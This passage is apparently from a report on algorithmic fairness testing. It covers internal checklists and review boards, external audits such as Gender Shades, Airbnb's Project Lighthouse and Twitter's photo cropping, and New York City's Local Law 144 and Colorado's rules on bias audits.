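Companies can also spread the cost of data by sharing it. In 2021 Meta released Casual Conversations, a collection of more than 45,000 videos of 3,011 paid participants who stated their age and gender. A team that builds face or speech software can use such a dataset without recruiting anyone or asking its own users for demographic details, which avoids the second loop over demographic data. But people who agree to appear in a public dataset may differ from a product's users, and videos of faces don't help a team test a résumé tool. If many developers adjust their systems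 to do well on the same dataset, good results on it will also become a weaker sign of how well those systems work for everyone else.

### Turning the request into a rule

If a company requires a fairness check before every release, teams no longer have to argue for each check, and a manager who wants to skip one has to explain why. Fairness checklists were an early attempt at this. In a 2020 study, Madaio and colleagues designed one with 48 practitioners and concluded that checklists could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and give individual advocates more authority. They also warned that a company's culture could affect how well a checklist worked. The study did not test whether teams that used the checklist found more disparities.

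Microsoft went further with its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook it published in 2022. In the accompanying assessment template, a team states which people might receive worse service from its system, which demographic groups it will prioritise and how the system might affect each one. The team can do this without having measured a disparity. But if it thinks a fairness goal doesn't apply to its system, it can write "N/A".

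Letting teams mark a fairness goal "N/A" brings back part of the original problem, because a team that has never looked for a disparity may see no reason to think the goal applies. Nahar and colleagues took the fairness goals in their experiment from Microsoft's template. One participant initially dismissed the goal on stereotyping, saying "I don't think this applies to this system", but added several harms after reading a story. A company could fix this by requiring a short test, or at least a second opinion, before accepting "N/A".

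The meetings that Nahar and colleagues observed also show that forms achieve little by themselves. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation in a design template. Another team completed its assessments after the work was done, solely to show clients that it had complied. This is symbolic compliance, in which people follow a rule outwardly without changing the practice it was meant to change. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made her, so a stricter rule might have produced more completed forms. It is less clear whether it would have led to more tests, since staff did the minimum even when their managers asked them directly.

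Review boards can provide someone to read the forms. Eight of the 17 people whom Hadley and colleagues interviewed said their organisation had a board that reviewed algorithms. The eight included everyone interviewed from health and finance. Five of the boards could stop a project and three could only give advice. In finance, a low-risk model might be approved almost instantly and a complex one within a month. At one health organisation, approval could take more than a year for a tool that would run inside electronic health records. These figures don't show how common boards are, because the researchers sought out people likely to take part in responsible AI work.

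It is also hard to tell whether the boards work. Some counted their reviews and approvals, but no interviewee could say what number would mean success. One suggested that not being sued might be a sign of it. A board could do well on all of these measures while approving every system without a fairness test.

Even when a rule leads to tests, the tests can be bad. The 2026 review describes companies in finance, human resources and healthcare that made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided the support or expertise to do it. In another study it covers, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to try to justify their model.

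Internal rules have become more common. Studies published in 2024 and 2025 describe mandatory checklists, internal audits, and risk thresholds that a system must meet before release. Deng and colleagues see this as progress from earlier years, when many companies published principles that had little effect on technical teams. To find out whether such rules increase testing, a company could introduce a rule to randomly chosen product teams six months before the others, then compare how many disaggregated evaluations each group ran and how many disparities each fixed.

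### When companies cut the staff

The people who apply a company's rules are vulnerable when it wants to save money. Hadley and colleagues note that several large technology companies prominently announced responsible AI teams and later dismantled them. One interviewee said that such staff were often among the first to lose their jobs because they did badly on performance measures designed for writing code. Other interviewees worried about what would happen to governance in an economic downturn.

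The staff also face a version of the evidence trap. If they prevent a failure, they have no failure to point to, and a manager may decide the company never needed them. A team that finds many disparities has more to show, but it also creates more work and delay for the people who decide its budget.

A company can also keep its rules but lose the people who help teams follow them. In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules. After a cut like this, product teams can still fill in the assessment, but fewer people may have the time or knowledge to question an "N/A". Nobody has published a count of fairness tests before and after such a cut, so its effect on testing is unknown.

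The 2026 review cites studies in which companies had made documentation for continuous model evaluation part of some employees' performance targets. This gives those employees something to show for a year in which nothing went wrong, although it may mainly increase the amount of documentation.

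## What outside audits and public exposure have led companies to do

An external audit is an evaluation that people outside a company design and run. Its appeal is that a company can dismiss its own fairness staff but has little control over researchers who work elsewhere. The outsiders pay for the first test, and a team inside the company can then show leadership a disparity in the company's product. In principle this breaks the evidence trap, but few researchers have gone back to check whether it did. The best-documented cases are face analysis software, Airbnb and Twitter's photo cropping. At Facebook, staff reportedly already had evidence of a disparity, and managers told them to stop looking.

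### Gender Shades and the companies it named

In April and May 2017, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs that guess whether a face is male or female. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. The photographs were official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist settled each person's skin type. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8% and 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

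The researchers also looked at South Africa alone, because worse photographs from some African parliaments might have explained the gap. South Africa's portraits were consistent, and its members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else.

On 19 December 2017, the researchers sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed. The *New York Times* wrote about the study and named the companies on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

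Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the new versions in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a small firm.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
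| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

Amazon and Kairos are the nearest thing to a comparison group in this field. If face analysis had been getting better everywhere, their programs should have improved too, yet in 2018 they did about as badly on darker-skinned women as the companies named in the first audit had done a year earlier. The comparison is limited because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so both might have improved a great deal from an even worse start. The researchers also chose Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because its chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem, but awareness alone had not brought its error rate down to Microsoft's. As a small firm, it may also have had less money to spend on a fix.

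Amazon's later results are better evidence. After the 2019 paper named the company, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reported a new test of its software, done in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.5 percentage points, compared with 31.4 in the earlier test. Celebrity photographs may be easier to classify, but that can't fully explain the difference, because software from Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points on the same photographs.

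So it seems likely that naming a company led it to fix the problem. It is harder to say whether the evidence or the embarrassment prompted the fix, because the companies got both within two months. Raji and Buolamwini think it helped to name several competitors at once, since none would want to be the last to improve. That fits what practitioners have told interviewers about the power of bad press. A team therefore can't expect the same result from giving its vice-president a confidential report with the same numbers.

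The companies spent money on more than software updates, but it is unclear how much of this they would have done anyway. Microsoft announced an internal ethics committee in March 2018, and IBM published a set of AI principles in May. IBM also assembled a large collection of face photographs from Flickr to make its training data more diverse. The people in the photographs had not agreed to this, so an audit meant to protect people with darker skin contributed to a new intrusion on privacy.

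The new versions were also better overall, as the last two columns of the table show. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Facebook staff, points out that companies might have made changes like IBM's even if they cared only about efficiency. The decision is easy when the fix for one group improves the average, so the case provides little evidence about what an audit achieves when a fix would reduce sales or accuracy.

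IBM's account of its own progress shows why outsiders should run the follow-up test as well as the first audit. IBM ran its own version of the audit, counting only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident, and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, roughly a tenth of the original figure. Raji and Buolamwini found a rate of 16.97%, about half the original. Three years later, Bakalar and colleagues repeated the claim of an almost tenfold reduction.

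### How far the improvements spread

Gender Shades tested only one task, guessing gender, and the improvements may not have extended much beyond it. In the celebrity test, Microsoft's gap on that task was only 0.25 points, but its gap in estimating age was 29.5 points, and Amazon's was 29.1. Both companies' age estimates were worst for darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks that auditors have publicly tested. Their sample was small, with 20 celebrities in each group, but gaps this large are hard to attribute to chance.

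After the follow-up audit, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

Even on gender, the improvement may not hold for new photographs. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024) tested software from Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ on 6,579 photographs of professional cricketers. For players from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies, Face++ was up to 38.5 percentage points less accurate on one sex than on the other. For players from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa, the largest gap was 10 points. On the parliamentary portraits in 2018, the widest gap for Face++ was 3.6 points. The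 2024 study also used versions of the photographs with added noise, blur or face masks, which could account for some of the difference, and only 14% of the players were women. Still, a buyer who relied on the 2018 result could have been misled about how well the product would work in Bangladesh.

Companies have also withdrawn or restricted products after audits. In June 2020, during the protests over racism in the United States, IBM stopped selling face recognition, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. Campaigners had been citing Gender Shades for two years by then, but the timing suggests that the protests mattered more.

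### Airbnb and Project Lighthouse

At Airbnb, hosts rather than an algorithm were turning guests away. Outside evidence was still followed by a permanent programme that measures how well the service works for different racial groups, something many product teams have failed to get.

Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, created 20 guest accounts without photographs that were identical except for the names. Half had names common among Black Americans and half had names common among white Americans. In July 2015 the researchers used the accounts to ask about roughly 6,400 listings in five US cities. Hosts said yes to about 50% of requests from guests with white-sounding names and 42% of requests from guests with Black-sounding names. The gap was similar for cheap and expensive listings, for Black and white hosts, and for hosts with one property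 or several. It disappeared among hosts who had recently had a Black guest. The researchers caution that hosts may also have inferred income or class from the names.

The researchers also estimated that a host who rejected a Black guest gave up $65 to $100 in expected revenue. Airbnb's commercial interest therefore aligned with its guests' interest, much as it had for the makers of face software.

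Airbnb commissioned a civil rights audit in 2016, and in 2018 it stopped showing hosts a guest's photograph until they had accepted the booking. The change responded to the complaints, but hosts in the experiment had discriminated on names alone, without seeing photographs. Airbnb later found that hiding the photographs had closed about a fifth of the gap in successful bookings between Black and white guests, a reduction of less than half a percentage point. Without a measurement programme, the company might have continued to believe that it had dealt with the problem.

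That programme, Project Lighthouse, began in 2020. Airbnb developed it with Color of Change, a civil rights organisation whose president says it negotiated the programme, so campaigners' pressure deserves some of the credit. The programme uses perceived race, the race others would assume a guest to be, and Airbnb says it doesn't link this information to particular people or accounts. This is a way around the second loop, over demographic data.

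The main measure is the share of US guests who get a confirmed reservation after clicking "Reserve". Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) has the latest results, for 2023.

| Perceived race | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| Asian | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| Other or unknown | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |

Airbnb emphasises that the gap between Black and white guests' booking success rates almost halved, from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023. The relative difference in their failure rates shrank less. In 2021, 8.6% of Black guests' booking attempts failed, 1.46 times the 5.9% rate for white guests. In 2023, the rates were 5.2% and 3.8%, a ratio of 1.37. Most of the progress came from bookings going through more often for everyone. One of the changes Airbnb credits made it harder for hosts to overlook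 a request.

These gaps are much smaller than the eight points in the experiment, partly because most guests now use Instant Book, which confirms a reservation without asking the host. Suppose 60% of attempts went through Instant Book and always succeeded, and Black and white guests used it equally often. The overall gap of 2.7 points in 2021 would then mean a gap of about 6.8 points among the requests that hosts decided. The figures also leave out anyone who gave up on Airbnb after earlier refusals.

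Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Airbnb's 2022 announcement put the 2021 success rate for Latino and Hispanic guests at 94.4%, higher than for white guests, while its 2024 report put the same rate at 93.4%. One figure is probably a typing error, but only the company has the records to determine which. No one has repeated the 2015 experiment on a comparable scale to see whether hosts still treat the two sets of names differently.

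Even so, the programme has lasted. By December 2024 Airbnb had a permanent anti-discrimination team and had published updates in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2024. The first published booking rates came seven years after the experiment. Individual complaints also continue. *Atlanta Woman Sues Airbnb, After Alleged Denial To Rent* (Michelle, 2026) reports that a Georgia woman is suing the company and a property owner, alleging that she faced discrimination because she is Black. A single lawsuit can't show whether discrimination has changed on average.

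### Twitter's photo cropping

Twitter used to crop large photographs for the preview in a user's feed with an algorithm that predicted where people would look first. In September 2020 users began posting tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, and found that the preview often showed the white face. Twitter replied that it had tested the algorithm for racial and gender bias before releasing it and had found none.

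Twitter then tested the cropping algorithm again on many more pairs of photographs. In May 2021 its researchers reported a 4% difference from an even split in favour of white people over Black people, and an 8% difference in favour of women over men. The racial bias was real but smaller than the most widely shared examples suggested, as expected when people share the crops that shock them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts that Twitter acknowledged the problem and stopped using the algorithm for most previews, showing the whole image instead.

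This is the clearest case of public complaints getting a company to pay for a better test. Twitter's earlier test had found no bias, and leadership could have stood by that result. A few hundred home-made examples didn't establish how the system behaved on average, but they justified another look, and a manager shouldn't need more than that from early evidence. The remedy was also unusually cheap. Most people were happy to see their own photographs uncropped, so Twitter didn't have to collect demographic data from its users or train a new model.

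That summer, Twitter also offered cash prizes to outsiders who could find other harms in the cropping model. The winning entry showed that the model tended to favor faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. For a prize of a few thousand dollars, the company learned about age and weight biases that its own study of race and gender was not designed to detect.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and within days the company laid off most of the machine-learning ethics group behind this work, as part of a much larger round of job cuts. The publicity over the cropping disparity did not protect the group's jobs. Removing the crop was a one-off change that needed no staff to maintain, but looking for other disparities would have required staff.

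### Evidence that Facebook already had

In July 2020 NBC News reported, citing current and former employees, that researchers at Instagram, which Facebook owns, had studied proposed rules for disabling accounts automatically. In mid-2019 they found that US users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts under the rules than users whose activity suggested they were white. The employees said managers told the researchers to stop this work and not to share the findings with colleagues. Instagram then adopted a slightly different version of the rules and did not allow the researchers to test it.

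Facebook did not deny telling some researchers to stop, but said their methods were flawed and that it was working out how to study race on its products responsibly. That same week, it announced new teams to look into racial bias on Facebook and Instagram. Advertisers were boycotting the company over hate speech at the time, so the news report was only one of several pressures.

The objection to the method may have had some substance. A difference in removal rates doesn't show that the rules were biased, because the groups might have broken the rules at different rates, and guessing race from activity is unreliable. The method that Bakalar and colleagues published the following year deals with the problem of different violation rates. It looks only at cases at the cut-off, where the system's confidence is just high enough to trigger action. Suppose 60% of group A's accounts at the cut-off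 really had broken the rules, but only 40% of group B's had. The system would then be disabling group B's accounts on weaker evidence, whatever the overall removal rates. The researchers also took a second method from psychology, which checks whether human reviewers are stricter with one group than another.

However, doubts about a method are a reason to fund a better test. According to the employees, the company ended the research and refused to let them test the revised rules. If that is right, this was not the evidence trap, because the researchers already had the strictest kind of evidence that leadership could ask for, a measured disparity in their own company's system, and were stopped because of it. The account comes from unnamed staff on one side of a dispute, so the managers may have had reasons that nobody reported. But it resembles how the British police chiefs responded when they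 learned that their face-recognition software was biased, and what practitioners described in interviews when they said leadership had dismissed their concerns.

Facebook's case in 2019 differed from the others in how public the evidence was, not in how strong it was. The few odd crops that Twitter's users made public were much weaker evidence than the Instagram study. Bakalar and colleagues make a related point from inside the company: when the unfairness lies in a product's basic goals, fixing it may require leadership to move significant resources. Measurement can show that this is needed, but leadership still has to decide to do it.

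### Access, data and legal risk

Most external audits begin after release, because outsiders can't test a product they can't use. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii were already selling their software to other developers when Buolamwini and Gebru tested it, and Airbnb had been operating for seven years before the 2015 experiment. In the meantime, people had been harmed by the errors. External audits can spare later users the same harm, but they come too late to replace testing before release.

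The company being tested can also hinder an audit. Edelman and colleagues had planned to collect about 10,000 responses across 20 metropolitan areas. Airbnb kept blocking their automated tools and then shut down the accounts, so they stopped at 6,400 responses from five cities. They had calculated that about 3,000 hosts would be enough to detect the main effect. They wanted the additional responses so they could study smaller groups, such as Black hosts, who made up about 7% of the total. Airbnb's intervention therefore didn't affect the main result, but it weakened the findings that might have helped explain it.

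Gender Shades avoided legal trouble by testing products that any developer could buy. Researchers who need fake accounts or automated tools usually break a website's terms of service, and in the United States they long feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In 2020 a federal court ruled that breaking such terms is not by itself a crime under that law. Researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination had brought the case. A company may still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

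Several proposals would better protect auditors by copying a practice from computer security, where companies commonly promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly. Raji and Buolamwini describe the disclosure of Gender Shades in computer security terms, with companies getting private notice and time to respond before the results were published with their names. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, called on developers of general-purpose AI to adopt standard flaw reports and to give good-faith researchers a safe harbour from legal action. Such a promise would cost a company very little compared with running its own tests, but the company would write the promise and so could decide which kinds of research count as good faith.

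Legal protection would not give outsiders demographic data. In all of the successful audits above, race or sex was visible in a photograph or suggested by a name. An outsider who wanted to audit a bank's fraud detector would have neither the transactions nor the customers' race. An outsider also could not have run the Instagram study, which needed records of users' activity. External audits are therefore more practical for products that handle faces, voices or text than for systems that sort people using a company's private records.

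Raji and colleagues warn that collecting more faces from an underrepresented group for a public test set can expose members of that group to the surveillance that the audit was supposed to make less harmful. They also caution against making systems better at tasks that may be harmful even when the systems work. A program that sorts every face into male or female will misdescribe some people however accurate it becomes on a benchmark.

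### Who chooses what to test

Outside auditors select products deliberately. Buolamwini and Gebru chose large companies that offered public demonstrations, and Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon after news of its work with police. These are sensible reasons, but they leave most products unaudited, and few fairness results are published in any case. Clarifai had a 19-point gap in late 2019, nearly two years after the first audit made headlines, which suggests that a company may do little while auditors are looking at its competitors.

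Audits can overlook groups in the same way. Auditors of face software have focused on skin type and two genders. Meanwhile, as Raji and colleagues note, a facial check locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts. The drivers discovered the fault when they could not start work and lost pay.

The people who pay for audits also have some say over which companies are audited. Four of the six researchers behind *Saving Face* worked for Google, and the paper tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. *Saving Face* reasonably explains that these three offered the widest range of face analysis. Employment by a technology company doesn't prevent good work, since Gebru worked for Microsoft when she helped to expose the flaws in its software. But a researcher whose salary or grant comes from one of a handful of large companies has a reason to audit other companies first, and readers can't tell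 which audits were never proposed.

The published successes give too favourable a picture for a similar reason. *Can AI be Auditable?* observes that most AI audits are internal and not always public. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) studied 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm over its harms, and traced a common path from discovery through public campaigning to the final decision. This is useful to campaigners, but the study covers only abandoned algorithms, so it can't show how many campaigns failed. *AI auditing* (2024) compared audits by regulators, journalists, academics and others, and concluded that only some had led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

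Researchers have since begun to audit newer products. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) audits image generators from Google and OpenAI for the gender and skin tone of the people they depict when the prompt mentions neither. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) audits agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. Such systems are harder to audit with the 2018 method. That audit asked software to classify photographs of parliamentarians, and each classification had a right answer, so IBM could not dispute that its software had got a third of darker-skinned women wrong. There is no correct skin tone for "a doctor", so a company can dispute the standard before it discusses the result. Models also change often, so an audit may describe a version that the company has already replaced. To learn whether these audits have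 any effect, someone would have to repeat them on later versions and include products that the first audit left out.

Auditors could examine how a company tests its products as well as the products' outputs. Raji and colleagues take the idea from tax offices in Australia and Malaysia, which began checking whether firms followed sound procedures for preparing their accounts instead of only reading the accounts they submitted. The firms then paid more of the tax they owed. An AI auditor using this approach would ask to see which groups the company had tested its product on before release and what it did about the results. A company could not satisfy that auditor by fixing a single published disparity, but the auditor would need either the company's permission or a law requiring it to give access.

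## What happened where testing was required by law

A legal duty to test can end the evidence trap, because a team no longer has to show harm to get a budget. Whether it does depends on which companies the law covers, what it accepts as a test and whether anyone checks compliance. New York City has the fullest record of how such a law has worked. Other governments have adopted broader rules but have delayed or begun to undo several of them.

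### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen people for jobs or promotions. The City Council passed it in late 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays. Employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias each year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the employer or the software vendor, although one of them usually hires the auditor.

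The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example in which a tool that screens résumés selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants:

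412 / 797 = 51.7%

170 / 390 = 43.6%

impact ratio for Black applicants = 43.6% / 51.7% = 0.84

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. In the department's second example, a tool rates applicants for "culture fit", and the impact ratio is 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool. The department tells employers that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", although other laws against discrimination still apply.

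These audits also measure less than a disaggregated evaluation does, because they compare how often a tool selects people from each group but not how often its decisions are correct. A tool that picked half of all applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1. An employer can therefore fully comply with the law without learning whether its software rejects good candidates more often in one group than in another.

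### Who published an audit

Five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

The other 95% had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and nobody has a formal way to challenge that decision.

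An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell why. The employer might not use such a tool, or it might have decided that the law doesn't apply, posted the audit somewhere obscure, or paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The same difficulty arises when a medical device's summary contains no results by group.

Employers also have a financial reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. A published audit could help someone sue them under federal discrimination law, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. If an audit cost $30,000, as in the earlier invented case, ignoring the law for a year would be cheaper on average unless the chance of paying the maximum fine was above about 5.5%. Any legal risk from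 publishing would raise that threshold.

In a longer search for *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, while an industry report found that more than 98% used applicant-tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies evaded it.

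Still, at least some of the 31 organisations probably tested because they had to. Nobody knows how many would have done so anyway.

### What the audits found

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold below which US regulators have traditionally looked more closely at a hiring process. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. This is the strongest evidence in the law's favour, because the audits found possible disparities without anyone having to prove one first.

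An earlier result sounds more reassuring. Wright and colleagues had 386 impact ratios from 13 different reports, and 96% of them were above 0.8. But one audit can contain many ratios. The department's résumé example has 23, and if each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio would be:

1 − 0.96²³ ≈ 61%

The ratios within an audit aren't independent, but the calculation shows that both findings can be true. It also shows that a single low ratio is weak evidence against a tool, since an auditor who compares many small groups will probably find one by chance.

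Missing demographic data make the results even harder to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The law requires employers to publish the number of people left out but sets no limit on that number.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could matter. Suppose a tool selected s of the a applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants have no recorded group. If all x belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between these limits:

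s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The department's résumé example leaves out 250 people. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 26.6% (170/640) to 65.6% (420/640). Divided by the white rate, that gives an impact ratio between 0.51 and 1.27, compared with the reported 0.84. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might really have been below 0.8 if every missing applicant belonged to one group, which they acknowledge is unlikely. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

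An auditor may use test data instead of data on real applicants when an employer has too few past applicants for a statistically significant result, and 16% of the reports used it. An applicant could learn almost nothing about the tool from two of these audits. One gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator, and in the other, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

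Auditors can also combine data from several employers and kinds of job, which can hide discrimination within each kind. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 25 of 100 Black applicants for office jobs, but does the reverse for warehouse jobs. Across both, it advances 75 of 200 people from each group, giving an impact ratio of 1. Yet it steers white applicants towards offices and Black applicants towards warehouses. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

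It is unclear whether employers changed anything after a bad result. Many audits don't identify the version of the tool, so a better ratio the following year could reflect new software, different applicants or a different choice of data. Some employers also replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so applicants couldn't compare the two.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called the city's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city depended on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called its 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

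The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, including questions about the data and the auditors' independence. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department had taken the 32 names from work by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. All of these companies had published something, so the department was checking employers that had at least tried to comply and missing those that had published nothing.

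In reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

The department was supposed to end the evidence trap, but it repeated it by wanting signs of a problem before paying to look for one. Applicants seldom know what software an employer used or how much weight it had, so they would rarely complain even if violations were common. The department therefore can't determine from the lack of complaints whether employers are obeying the law.

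The department's budget constraint was probably real, as it is for many product teams, but a small random check would have cost far less than investigating every employer. If a fifth of employers were breaking the law, the department could expect to find about 20 violations by asking 100 randomly chosen employers to show how they used their hiring software. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it could do so and rarely did.

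The department may now be more willing to investigate. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took charge in early 2026, and the city has given the department more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's early priorities and advises companies to list the employment tools they use. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the City Council also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

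### Where the four-fifths rule came from

The 0.8 threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, is older than the software it is now used to judge. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to guidance that California issued in 1972. One account from the time describes the threshold as a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. Officials needed a quick calculation because few could run a statistical test. Federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 to help decide which hiring processes to investigate, when the main federal agency for job discrimination faced as many as 80,000 investigations a year.

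To win a US disparate impact case, a worker has to identify the practice that caused the disparity and usually shows that the gap is statistically significant. The four-fifths rule was never the legal definition of disparate impact, and courts give it less weight than significance tests. Watkins and Chen cite a recent case in which meeting the rule was not enough to protect an employer.

New York's own example shows how the rule can mislead. The tool's impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, so it passes. But with 390 Black and 797 white applicants, a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time if the tool were equally likely to select people from both groups. The tool fails for Native American women, whose ratio is 0.79. But it selected seven of only 17, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The auditor could also leave out their ratio because they make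 up less than 2% of the data.

The discrimination that Edelman and colleagues found on Airbnb would have passed too, because the hosts' acceptance rates of 42% and 50% also give a ratio of 0.84.

A ratio based on the median score has a further weakness, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for a job, and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them come from A, the selection rates are 16% for A and 4% for B, and the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.25.

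Defenders of a simple measure are partly right that it gives every employer the same calculation, and that a perfect measure nobody calculates would be worse. Gerchick and colleagues could compare 116 audits only because most of them reported the same figures. New York also makes employers publish the number of applicants in each group, so anyone can run the significance test that the law leaves out. A better law could keep the ratio and add a significance test, results for each type of job, and results at the employer's actual cut-off score.

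### Colorado's two approaches

A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit or shopping records, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected characteristics. The state's Division of Insurance started with governance rules, which since November 2023 have required life insurers to document how they test for unfair discrimination, what they find and what they do about it. The division extended these requirements to car and health insurers in October 2025.

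The division has found it harder to prescribe the test itself. In September 2023 it published a draft for life insurers. They would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums after adjusting for ordinary factors such as age. An insurer that found a statistically significant gap of five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, would have to find out which data had caused it. Two years later the division still had not adopted the draft.

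The draft would fix two of New York's weaknesses. Insurers could test without asking anyone's race, and a bad result would lead to a defined next step. But estimates based on names and addresses can understate a gap, as the LinkedIn system showed, and a fixed threshold gives insurers a reason to aim just below it. The delay suggests that agreeing on a test is much harder than agreeing that companies should test.

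Colorado's broader AI Act, passed in 2024, covered systems that help make important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and other services. It required companies that use such systems to assess the risk of discrimination every year and take reasonable care to prevent it. A company that discovered discrimination would have 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. On its own, a duty to report discrimination could discourage companies from looking for it, as Polinsky and Shavell found for product risks. The annual assessment was meant to make them look anyway, although a company could complete one without comparing error rates.

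The Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Businesses objected to its cost, and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it with reservations, pressed for a narrower law. In August 2025 lawmakers postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

### The EU AI Act

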